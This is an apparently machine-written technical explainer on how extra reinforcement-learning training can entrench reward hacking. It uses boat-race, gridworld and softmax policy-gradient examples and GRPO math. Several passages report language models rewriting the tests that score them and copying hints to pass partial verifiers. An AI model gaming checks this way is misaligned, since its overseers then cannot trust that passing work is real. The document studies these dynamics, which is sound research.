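# When extra reinforcement learning compute entrenches reward-satisfying but unintended behaviour

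## What it means for a policy to settle on the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, an automatic rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to teach simulated robots to walk and to make language models better at code and mathematics. The score only approximates what the designer wants, so a system can settle on behaviour that scores well without doing the intended task. More training sometimes fixes this and sometimes makes it worse, and the designer usually can't predict which from the score alone.

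The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Its points come from hitting targets along the route, however, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. It also scored more than is possible by completing the course normally. This matters more than the comparison with humans, because it means that a person who cared only about points should also have gone to the lagoon.

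Language models can learn unintended ways to earn reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that train on coding tasks where they can alter the tests that score them. During training, the models start rewriting the tests, though no prompt suggests it.

### Policies, returns and updates

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For the boat, an action is a steering command. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far.

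A rollout, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$, is one complete attempt, such as a whole race or response, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Its return is the sum of those rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy's value is its average return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)]$, which training is meant to increase.

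The intended objective is what the designer actually wants done. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for how well a policy does it. In CoastRunners $J$ adds up targets and $J^*$ would measure racing. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on $J$ without achieving the intended objective, and reward hacking is what happens when $J$ rises while $J^*$ falls or stays flat. (The literature has several near-synonyms. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimization and specification gaming among them.)

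Some training rewards only the final outcome, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. On tasks where an untrained policy almost never reaches the outcome, it has little to learn from, so designers can add terms that reward progress along the way. The result is a shaped reward, $r_{\text{shaped}} = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{guide}}$. The guiding terms can change which policy is best. According to DeepMind (2020), this happened with the boat, where the shaping reward for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal policy.

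Training reinforces actions by comparing their results with a baseline, the policy's average. The difference is called the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average return $J(\pi_\theta)$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

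The simplest case is worth looking at closely. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, treat a problem with one situation, a few actions and one adjustable number per action (a higher number means a higher probability). The update is

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta \, \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. So the push on an action is its advantage *multiplied by its probability*. An action that the policy almost never takes gets almost no push, however good it is. Most of the trouble with stuck policies comes from that multiplication. When training works from sampled rollouts, as it does in practice, the same thing shows up more bluntly: a behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample contributes nothing.

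### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of two algorithms that recur in the robot and language-model cases, limits how far the policy moves in one update. It maximises the average of $\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A)$, where $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than average. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. In practice, PPO also trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the average used to compute advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

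The clip limits each update but not the total change over many updates. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, thirteen updates in the same direction can multiply a behaviour's probability by more than ten, so an exploit can go from 1 percent of rollouts to over 10 percent without any single large update.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of response $i$:

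$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Here the reward $R_i$ is 1 if a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite, accepts the response, and 0 if not. Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If the two passed because they rewrote the tests, they still get +1.7. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so the lines that tampered with the tests get as much credit as any legitimate work around them. If all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

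Language-model training often penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this training. The objective becomes $J(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

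### Almost every reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the mismatch between training reward and true reward precise. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The problem arises when the proxy reward ranks two policies in one order and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the training reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic gets a training reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen gets 0 and is worth 2. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem, even though the kitchen still counts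 for nothing, because the two rewards then never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are always hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy identically. Real training rewards meet neither condition, so hackability is normal and can't by itself distinguish the runs that go wrong from those that don't. The definition requires only that the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It doesn't cover whether training would move from one of those policies to the other, and the effect of extra compute depends on that.

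### Three situations behind one flat curve

A policy's training reward can climb and level off without the policy doing the intended task, for three possible reasons. The exploit may be the best policy under the training reward (a winning exploit). Doing the task may earn more reward, but training cannot reach a policy that does it (a trapped policy). Or training may not have finished (an undertrained policy). The reward curve alone cannot distinguish these cases because the designer seldom knows the highest achievable reward. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as starting a run from a policy that already does the task.

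The boat's behaviour is a winning exploit because it earns more points in the lagoon than by racing. The more thoroughly training searches, the more reliably it settles on the lagoon, and further compute goes into timing the targets better. A policy that still races as intended under such a reward isn't safe either, because it may only be insufficiently optimised. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often converges on policies that are far from optimal, so better optimisation can suddenly produce a different kind of behaviour. They cite a simulated running robot that started cartwheeling and scored so well that it broke the simulator. Only changing the reward or limiting how far training may go helps here.

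A trapped policy is at a local optimum, where no small change improves its training reward even though a distant policy would score higher. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give a clear example in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They used GRPO to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. In one of these, Island Navigation, the model must walk to a goal without stepping into water, and the training reward matches what the designer wants. The smaller models still learned to walk into the water. The model loses a point for every step, and drowning ends the episode, so drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering for a long time. If no rollout in a group reaches the goal, GRPO can only compare drowning with wandering, so it reinforces drowning. The 7-billion-parameter model failed the same way. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal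 and scored about +45, close to the maximum, but other runs of the same model did not, and Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about attributing the success to scale.

Extra compute on a trapped policy mostly produces more of the same behaviour. It helps if it produces a rollout of the better behaviour, and hurts to the extent that it makes such rollouts rarer before one appears. These experiments use groups of four rollouts, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only 0.4 percent of groups.

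More compute is enough to fix an undertrained policy. Çağatan and Zhao also give an example of this in Distributional Shift, where the model must get past a lake of lava whose edges move between training and testing. Reward rose steadily during training at all four model sizes, and performance on the test version rose with it.

It can be hard to tell a trapped policy from an undertrained one. Mei and colleagues show this with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 percent is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the best action starts at 1 percent, it takes more than 7,000. The update rule multiplies each action's probability by its advantage over the average reward. With the bad start the average reward is 0.149, so the push on the best action is $0.01 \times 0.851 \approx 0.009$, and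 on the second-best $0.05 \times 0.751 \approx 0.038$. The second-best action grows four times as fast and soon dominates. The average reward is then close to 0.9, which leaves the best action an advantage of only 0.1, multiplied by a tiny probability. Someone watching this run at update 2,000 would see the reward flat at 0.9 and could reasonably call it converged.

Mei and colleagues prove that in this setting the policy always escapes eventually. Its shortfall from the optimum after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever reaches. But the proof assumes exact gradients, in which every action contributes to every update. Training on samples has no such guarantee. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) warns that the random variation in a policy's own choices may not provide enough exploration to reach an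 optimal policy, and *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) finds that the standard estimator needs a very large amount of experience to leave a region where the policy has concentrated its probability on poor actions. Even exact gradients fail if training never visits some situation, since nothing then corrects what the policy does there. Whether a policy is trapped therefore depends partly on the compute available, because a policy that needs a thousand times that amount to escape is trapped in practice.

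### When the exploit and the task tie

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the boat race as a small track of tiles, and researchers often use this version in experiments. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point per step, while a hidden performance measure counts its net clockwise progress. Stepping on and off one arrow tile repeatedly earns exactly as many points as driving laps.

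Çağatan and Zhao's models settled on the back-and-forth loop at every size. The two larger ones earned about 22 points of visible reward, with hidden performance near zero. The paper treats this as a failure of exploration, because the better policy of completing laps never appeared in the samples. That explanation seems only half right, since laps would have earned little more visible reward. Going on and off an arrow takes two steps and nets 1 point, so a 50-step episode can earn at most 25 points, whether the model loops or completes laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed proper laps with no training on the task, earned 24. A looping model that stumbled on laps would have gained a couple of points at most, so training would have done very little to reinforce the switch.

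In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained ten small policies on the true measure, and all ten learned to drive laps. They then shifted each network's weights to change its behaviour as much as possible while holding the arrow-tile reward steady. Three of the ten ended up oscillating on a single arrow, with no net progress. Because this was a deliberate search, the result does not estimate how often ordinary training would drift there, but it does show that these policies could stop driving laps without losing reward. When two behaviours earn the same reward, the one that training finds first tends to stay, and the reward provides no signal for extra compute to correct it.

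(By the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, a perfect looper and a perfect lapper aren't a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks them equal. Let the lapper waste one step now and then, and they are.)

### Entrenchment, weak and strong

An exploit is entrenched if it persists under further training, and weakly entrenched if it persists while the reward stays the same. A winning exploit is weakly entrenched almost by definition, since training reinforces behaviour that gets high reward. A trapped policy is weakly entrenched because its samples contain nothing better to reinforce.

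In the strong sense, a policy has settled on the wrong behaviour if the exploit persists even after the designer has corrected the reward. The correction makes the exploit worth less than the intended behaviour, but it doesn't itself change the policy. Whether the policy recovers depends on how much probability it still gives the intended behaviour. A simple example uses Mei and colleagues' update rule and step size of 0.4 with just two behaviours: the task, now worth 1, and the exploit, now worth 0. If the old training left the task at 1 percent probability, the policy needs about 135 updates to return to even odds. At 0.01 percent, it needs about 12,500. More compute spent before the correction can therefore increase the number of updates needed after it.

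GRPO with a pass-or-fail verifier can make the wrong behaviour harder to correct. If all eight responses to a prompt are exploits and the corrected verifier rejects them all, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so the corrected reward contributes no gradient. If the run has a KL penalty, that penalty would still pull the policy back towards its reference.

It is less clear how often strong entrenchment happens in large models. Wang and colleagues report that misbehaviour arising from reward hacking can survive later safety training, which is suggestive. But safety training tests entrenchment less directly than correcting the reward on the task where the exploit arose, because it may never put the model back in the situations where the exploit was rewarded.

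## Why further training strengthens an exploit

A policy in reinforcement learning produces its own training data. It samples rollouts, the verifier scores them, the update raises the probability of high-scoring rollouts, and the next batch comes from the changed policy. So a rewarded behaviour that appears more often in one batch gets more of that batch's reinforcement and appears even more often in the next. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, a study of simplified training runs by the research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

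Reinforcement learning also produces useful behaviour through this loop. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning after pretraining works largely by selecting among strategies the language model learned in pretraining, and improving those strategies sometimes contributes less to the gains. If one of the strategies is an exploit, it is subject to the same selection, and how often the model uses it at the start matters a lot.

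### A race between three behaviours

Suppose a policy fails at a task with probability 0.989 and gets a reward of 0, uses an exploit with probability 0.01 and gets 1, and does the task as intended with probability 0.001 and gets 1.2. The designer has ranked these outcomes correctly, since the intended behaviour gets the highest reward.

The average reward at the start is 0.0112. The plain softmax gradient changes each behaviour's logit (the adjustable number behind its probability) at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage:

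| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Initial change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.989 | 0 | −0.0112 | −0.0111 |
| Exploit | 0.010 | 1 | 0.9888 | 0.0099 |
| Intended | 0.001 | 1.2 | 1.1888 | 0.0012 |

The intended behaviour receives 20 percent more reward each time it occurs, but the exploit occurs ten times as often, so the exploit's logit grows about eight times as fast.

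Under these equations, the exploit becomes as common as failure at about $t = 52$, where $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. By then there are about 84 exploits for every intended rollout, up from 10 at the start. The intended behaviour also becomes more common, rising from 0.1 to about 0.6 percent, because both behaviours take probability from failure.

Then it starts to shrink. The average reward passes 0.99 soon after $t = 100$, but the intended behaviour keeps getting rarer until around $t = 7{,}300$, when it appears in roughly one rollout in 5,000, a fifth of its rate before training. It then recovers and overtakes the exploit at about $t = 28{,}000$. At a step size of 0.4, the exploit needs about 130 updates to become as common as failure, and the intended behaviour needs about 70,000 to become as common as the exploit. For nearly all of that time the average reward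 stays within 0.01 of 1, so the reward curve looks flat.

The dip is surprising, because the intended behaviour earns more than the average at every moment and its logit never stops rising. The exploit's logit rises faster, though, and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The exploit's advantage works out as

$$1 - \bar r = \pi(\text{failure}) - 0.2\,\pi(\text{intended}),$$

which for a long time is close to the share of rollouts that still fail. Until failures are less than a fifth as common as intended rollouts, at about $t = 14{,}000$, the exploit looks better than average and its logit keeps growing, with its own large probability multiplying whatever small advantage it has left.

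For three actions with rewards $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$, Mei and colleagues show that the best action's probability has passed its lowest point by the time it is $(r_2 - r_3)/(2(r_1 - r_2))$ times the worst action's. Here that ratio is $1/0.4 = 2.5$, so failure has to become considerably rarer than the already rare intended behaviour before the intended behaviour starts to recover for good. A smaller reward advantage raises the ratio, which would be 25 if the intended behaviour had a reward of 1.02 instead of 1.2.

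### The same race without the probability factor

Taking the probability out of the update shows how much of this delay it causes. Replicator dynamics, a model that biologists use for competing populations, lets each behaviour's logit grow at a rate equal to its advantage alone. Each probability is then proportional to its starting value times an exponential in its reward:

$$\pi_t(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)\,t}.$$

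In a problem with a single situation, natural policy gradient follows this equation. (It rescales the ordinary gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities.)

The exploit overtakes failure at $t = 4.6$, when $0.01\,e^{t} = 0.989$. The intended behaviour accounts for 11 percent of rollouts by then, since its higher reward compounds from the first step. The exploit peaks at about 67 percent around $t = 7.1$, when the average reward reaches 1 and the exploit's advantage disappears. The intended behaviour overtakes the exploit at $t = 11.5$, when $0.001\,e^{1.2t} = 0.01\,e^{t}$, and accounts for about 85 percent of rollouts by $t = 20$.

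| | Softmax gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit overtakes failure | $t \approx 52$ | $t = 4.6$ |
| Exploits per intended rollout at that point | about 84 | 4 |
| Intended behaviour overtakes exploit | $t \approx 28{,}000$ | $t = 11.5$ |

The times in the two columns are in different units, because a step of the same size changes the policy by different amounts in the two methods, so it is safer to compare times within a column. The intended behaviour takes 2.5 times as long as the exploit did under replicator dynamics, and over 500 times as long under the softmax gradient.

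With enough compute, training fixes the problem in both columns, because the reward ranks the intended behaviour first. Under replicator dynamics, a designer who saw that two-thirds of rollouts were exploits at $t = 7$ would be right to keep training. Under the softmax gradient, continuing would also work eventually, but a run limited to 10,000 updates would end with fewer intended rollouts than it began with.

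### How long escape can take

Later work on softmax policy gradients has given this effect several names. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes a "gravity well", in which training first draws the policy towards a suboptimal action and then slows its progress towards the best one. When the best action's probability is close to 0, it is "rather easy" for the update to move the policy more towards an inferior action than the best one, and this can last for many steps. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) uses the term "self-trapping" and notes that escape can take exponential time even with exact gradients. It proposes weighting each update by the advantage times the action's surprisal, which is larger for rarer actions and so directly counteracts the probability factor.

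The guarantees depend heavily on the starting probabilities. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that if a policy starts with equal probability on each of $K$ actions, its shortfall after $t$ updates is at most $5K^2/t$, which is $45/t$ for three actions. Their bound for an arbitrary start is $1/(c^2 t)$, which becomes 25 million divided by $t$ when $c$ is the one-in-5,000 low point above. Both are upper bounds, and the run above does better than its bound, but the gap between them gives a fair sense of how much the starting point matters.

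An entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, changes the convergence rate. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the policy then converges exponentially fast to a softened optimum, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the bonus. When rewards are close together, this optimum gives substantial probability to lower-reward actions unless $\tau$ is small. In the example, $\tau$ can't exceed about 0.087 if the softened optimum is to contain at least ten intended rollouts per exploit, and a stronger bonus would leave more exploits in the final policy.

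The argument so far assumes that each action has its own logit, which can be changed independently. This doesn't hold for neural networks, which share parameters between behaviours, so an update that favours one can raise or lower another. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) examines a simple case in which the logits are weighted sums of shared features. Researchers had earlier published a theorem giving a condition under which training should reach the best action from any start, but they later found a counterexample. The 2025 paper proves convergence under a stronger assumption, so even a guarantee of eventually escaping an exploit needs extra conditions when parameters are shared.

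### What sampling adds

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. In the example, a group of 16 rollouts contains an intended one 1.6 percent of the time and an exploit about 15 percent of the time. About one group in 450 contains both.

GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so it can favour the intended behaviour over the exploit for its higher reward only when both appear in the same group. One exploit that earns 1 among 15 failures gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. One intended rollout that earns 1.2 among 15 failures gets the same advantage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference in reward. In groups without both behaviours, the higher reward therefore gives the intended behaviour no edge, and the exploit is ten times as common.

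The same division by the standard deviation helps later, once exploits dominate. A single intended rollout among 15 exploits again gets an advantage of 3.9, although its reward is only 0.2 higher than theirs. In the idealised case of very large groups, the division changes how fast the policy trains but not the path it follows. The policy still passes through the low point of one intended rollout in 5,000, but the intended behaviour overtakes the exploit at a little over $t = 300$, compared with about $t = 10$ for the exploit to overtake failure. GRPO should therefore be much less prone to the longest plateaus than the plain gradient. Small groups reduce that benefit, because no rollout in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.9, however rare it is, and when one rollout in 5,000 is intended, only 0.3 percent of groups contain one.

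For problems with a single situation, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extends the guarantee of eventual escape from exact gradients to sampled ones, so the expected shortfall after $t$ updates still shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof requires a step size of $\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2}R_{\max}^3)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between rewards, $K$ is the number of actions, and $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards. For the three behaviours, that is about 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the 0.4 used above. The paper also finds that sampled training has the same plateaus as exact training, and constructs a problem in which the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

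Developers face the same problem when they want to make a rare behaviour more common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with about 500 billion parameters that Reflection wanted to decline factual questions it couldn't answer. The initial policy rarely did this, so before reinforcement learning Reflection fine-tuned the model on a set of examples, about two-thirds of which were abstentions. It then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose responses all received the same reward. Wrong answers fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable. An exploit that is already common in the starting policy can be reinforced without this kind of preparation.

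### When the verifier pays both the same

The example so far gives the intended behaviour a higher reward. Many verifiers only accept or reject, so a correct program and one that games the tests both earn 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when exploits gain ground under such a reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the practice of training language models on automatic checks.)

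They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), exploits that the verifier accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities of the three groups. The acceptance rate is $p = p_G + p_H$, which is also the average reward, and the hacked share is $q = p_H/p$. Training follows the exact gradient of $p$, in steps small enough to treat time as continuous, so the acceptance rate can never fall, but the hacked share can rise or fall.

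To see which way, it's easier to track the log-odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, which rise exactly when $q$ rises. For each group $S$, let $s_S = \nabla_\theta \log p_S$ be the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. If training moves the parameters along $g = \nabla_\theta p$, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\dot z = (s_H - s_G)^\top g.$$

The gradient $g$ has two expressions. Accepted responses consist of $G$ and $H$, so $g = p\,[(1-q)s_G + q s_H]$. Total probability is always 1, so anything that raises acceptance lowers rejection by the same amount, and $g = -(1-p)s_N$. Multiplying the first expression by $1-p$ and the second by $p$, then adding them, gives

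$$g = p(1-p)\,\big[(s_G - s_N) + q(s_H - s_G)\big].$$

Substituting this into $\dot z$ yields the result:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)^\top(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The hacked share grows if and only if the bracket is positive.

Hack bias represents the feedback loop. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the other quantities are fixed. Leakage measures a side effect of learning to do the task. It is positive when the parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. This could happen in coding if learning to attend closely to the expected outputs helps a model write a correct program but helps it even more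 to copy those outputs into the code. Leakage can also be negative, and the hacked share falls if it is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

Putting the three behaviours into this formula, with a separate logit for each, makes leakage exactly −1 and hack bias $2q$. The bracket is then $2q - 1$, so the exploits' share of accepted responses grows whenever it is above half. In the example, it starts at 91 percent. Restoring the 1.2 reward for the intended behaviour raises the threshold only from 50 to about 55 percent while nearly all rollouts fail.

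If the intended behaviour earns more reward than the exploit, it eventually becomes more common than the exploit. But if both earn 1 and the exploit starts ahead, the exploit's lead keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training continues.

A rising hacked share doesn't by itself mean that performance is getting worse. Correct responses have probability $p_G = p(1-q)$, which changes at the rate

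$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

Training gains correct responses as acceptance rises and loses them as the hacked share rises. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces reward hacking, where reward rises while correctness falls, if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. In the three-behaviour race, the hacked share climbs from the first update, but correctness also improves until about $t = 52$. An auditor who checked the policy at $t = 20$ and $t = 40$ would find more correct rollouts the second time and might reasonably conclude that training was working.

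The same pattern appeared in small simulated decision problems where the policy used shared features. When exploits began at 10 percent of accepted responses, correctness and reward both improved. At 30 percent, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined throughout. In the 30 percent run, the hacked share grew alongside acceptance, whereas with separate logits it would have shrunk. Leakage must have slowed that growth less than the −1 of the separate-logit case, so sharing parameters brought the threshold below 30 percent.

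The language-model experiment is more realistic, though still small. Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and a verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent exploits and 40 percent rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. A correction based on audits reversed the trend.

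Correct responses and exploits were equally common in the fine-tuning data and earned the same reward, yet the policy moved almost entirely to exploits. The experiment doesn't show why. Copying a hint is easier than applying the rules, so leakage may have favoured copying, or the policy may already have produced more exploits than correct responses when GRPO began.

The growth condition gives the direction only at the current policy, and every quantity in the bracket changes as the parameters move. A positive value now therefore doesn't guarantee growth later. Even while $q$ grows, its growth can slow, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as acceptance approaches 1. Leakage could also change sign, for example if the network came to represent the exploit and the task more separately. Moya and colleagues add that adaptive optimisers, gradient clipping and KL penalties can each alter the dynamics.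 A designer can't simply compute the bracket during a run, because that requires knowing which accepted responses are correct, and the verifier doesn't provide this information.

### Forecasting growth from the first step

Reflection used the same reasoning to forecast how common a behaviour would be after reinforcement learning. Other developers had reported that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviour is already in place after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate examples. Reflection found that the fine-tuned model was informative, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. It therefore combined the behaviour's frequency after fine-tuning with a measure of how much the reward favours it.

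Let $\pi$ be the fraction of rollouts that show the behaviour, and let $g$ now stand for the gap between their rewards and those of the other rollouts, in within-group standard deviations. The behaviour's average advantage is then $g(1-\pi)$ and that of everything else is $-g\pi$. Multiplying each advantage by its probability and subtracting gives the change in the log-odds $L$:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

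where $\kappa\eta$ is a single constant for the training recipe. Behaviours with positive $g$ spread, those with negative $g$ die out, and those with $g$ near zero stay at their starting frequency.

Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes it behave like the softmax gradient. Under strict replicator dynamics, the log-odds would grow at a constant rate. Here, for the same $g$, they grow 25 times faster when the behaviour appears in half of rollouts than when it appears in 1 percent. An exploit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly with no change to the reward.

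The forecast needs little data. Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of scored responses before the first update, and fitted $\kappa\eta$ once, on one completed run. A companion equation, $dR/dt = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, predicts that average reward rises at a rate proportional to the spread of rewards within groups. Across 318 training runs, its predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the share of tasks the starting model could solve in at least one of several attempts.

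Those figures are for gains in reward and don't show how accurately the method forecasts exploits. For misbehaviours, the method mostly predicts direction. With the same constant and only measurements from before training, the equation predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes against heavily templated answers and unnecessary formatting. These faults are fairly mild, and all the evidence comes from one developer's training recipe.

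The three-behaviour race also shows a weakness in the equation, which treats all the alternatives to a behaviour as a single block. The intended behaviour always earns more than the average of its alternatives, so its $g$ stays positive and the equation predicts steady growth. But under the softmax gradient, the intended behaviour shrinks for thousands of units of time because one alternative grows faster. Measuring $g$ again halfway through wouldn't help, because it would still be positive. A forecast for a rare behaviour would need to compare it with its strongest alternative.

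A behaviour's payoff can also change during training. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, introduces the "learnability" of a skill, which is how quickly practice increases its reward. A clumsy exploit may start with a low $g$ and reach a high one after some practice, and a forecast made before the first update would not account for this increase. The intended behaviour can also improve with practice, but it gets less practice while it is rare.

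Reflection also saw a behaviour spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. Some training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to curb the habit. The selective advantage within any one type of task can't explain this spread, because part of the pressure came from other types of task.

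*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to separate such pressures. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, which the team verified empirically across several training pipelines and models. The Beam equation uses a measured advantage to forecast how a behaviour will spread, whereas the decomposition is meant to explain the change so that designers can act on its cause. If an exploit spreads because the verifier rewards it, a designer can fix the verifier, but if it spreads because training reinforces it along with legitimate progress on the task, removing its reward may not remove all of the pressure behind it.

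## How long an exploit takes to spread, measured and forecast

In experiments that tracked exploits through training, a working exploit took anywhere from about 25 steps to longer than the researchers could wait to spread. A wide range is expected, since in the growth equations the time depends on starting probabilities, rewards and the details of the update. But someone about to launch a run needs an estimate for that run, and methods of estimating have to be tested on real training runs to find out which are reliable.

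### Model size and training steps

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic attempt to measure how reward hacking grows with the resources given to a policy. The researchers built nine training rewards across four simulated environments (highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), each differing from the true reward in a plausible way, such as underweighting a penalty. They trained policies on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. They mostly varied the size of the neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

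True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a threshold size, a drop the paper calls a phase transition. In one traffic case, the policy controls a few cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the training reward measures average speed. With small policies, the controlled cars merge and slow the other cars slightly. Larger policies keep the controlled cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway far outnumber the stopped ones, but the average commute gets much longer.

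It would be easy to read this as a result about training for longer, and it isn't one. The phase transitions appear when one compares separate policies of different sizes, so they don't show a single policy switching behaviour in the middle of a run. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps in only one experiment, and used two others to vary how finely the policy could act and how well it could observe:

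| What varied | Environment | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All nine cases | Generally rose | Fell in five cases, suddenly in four |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
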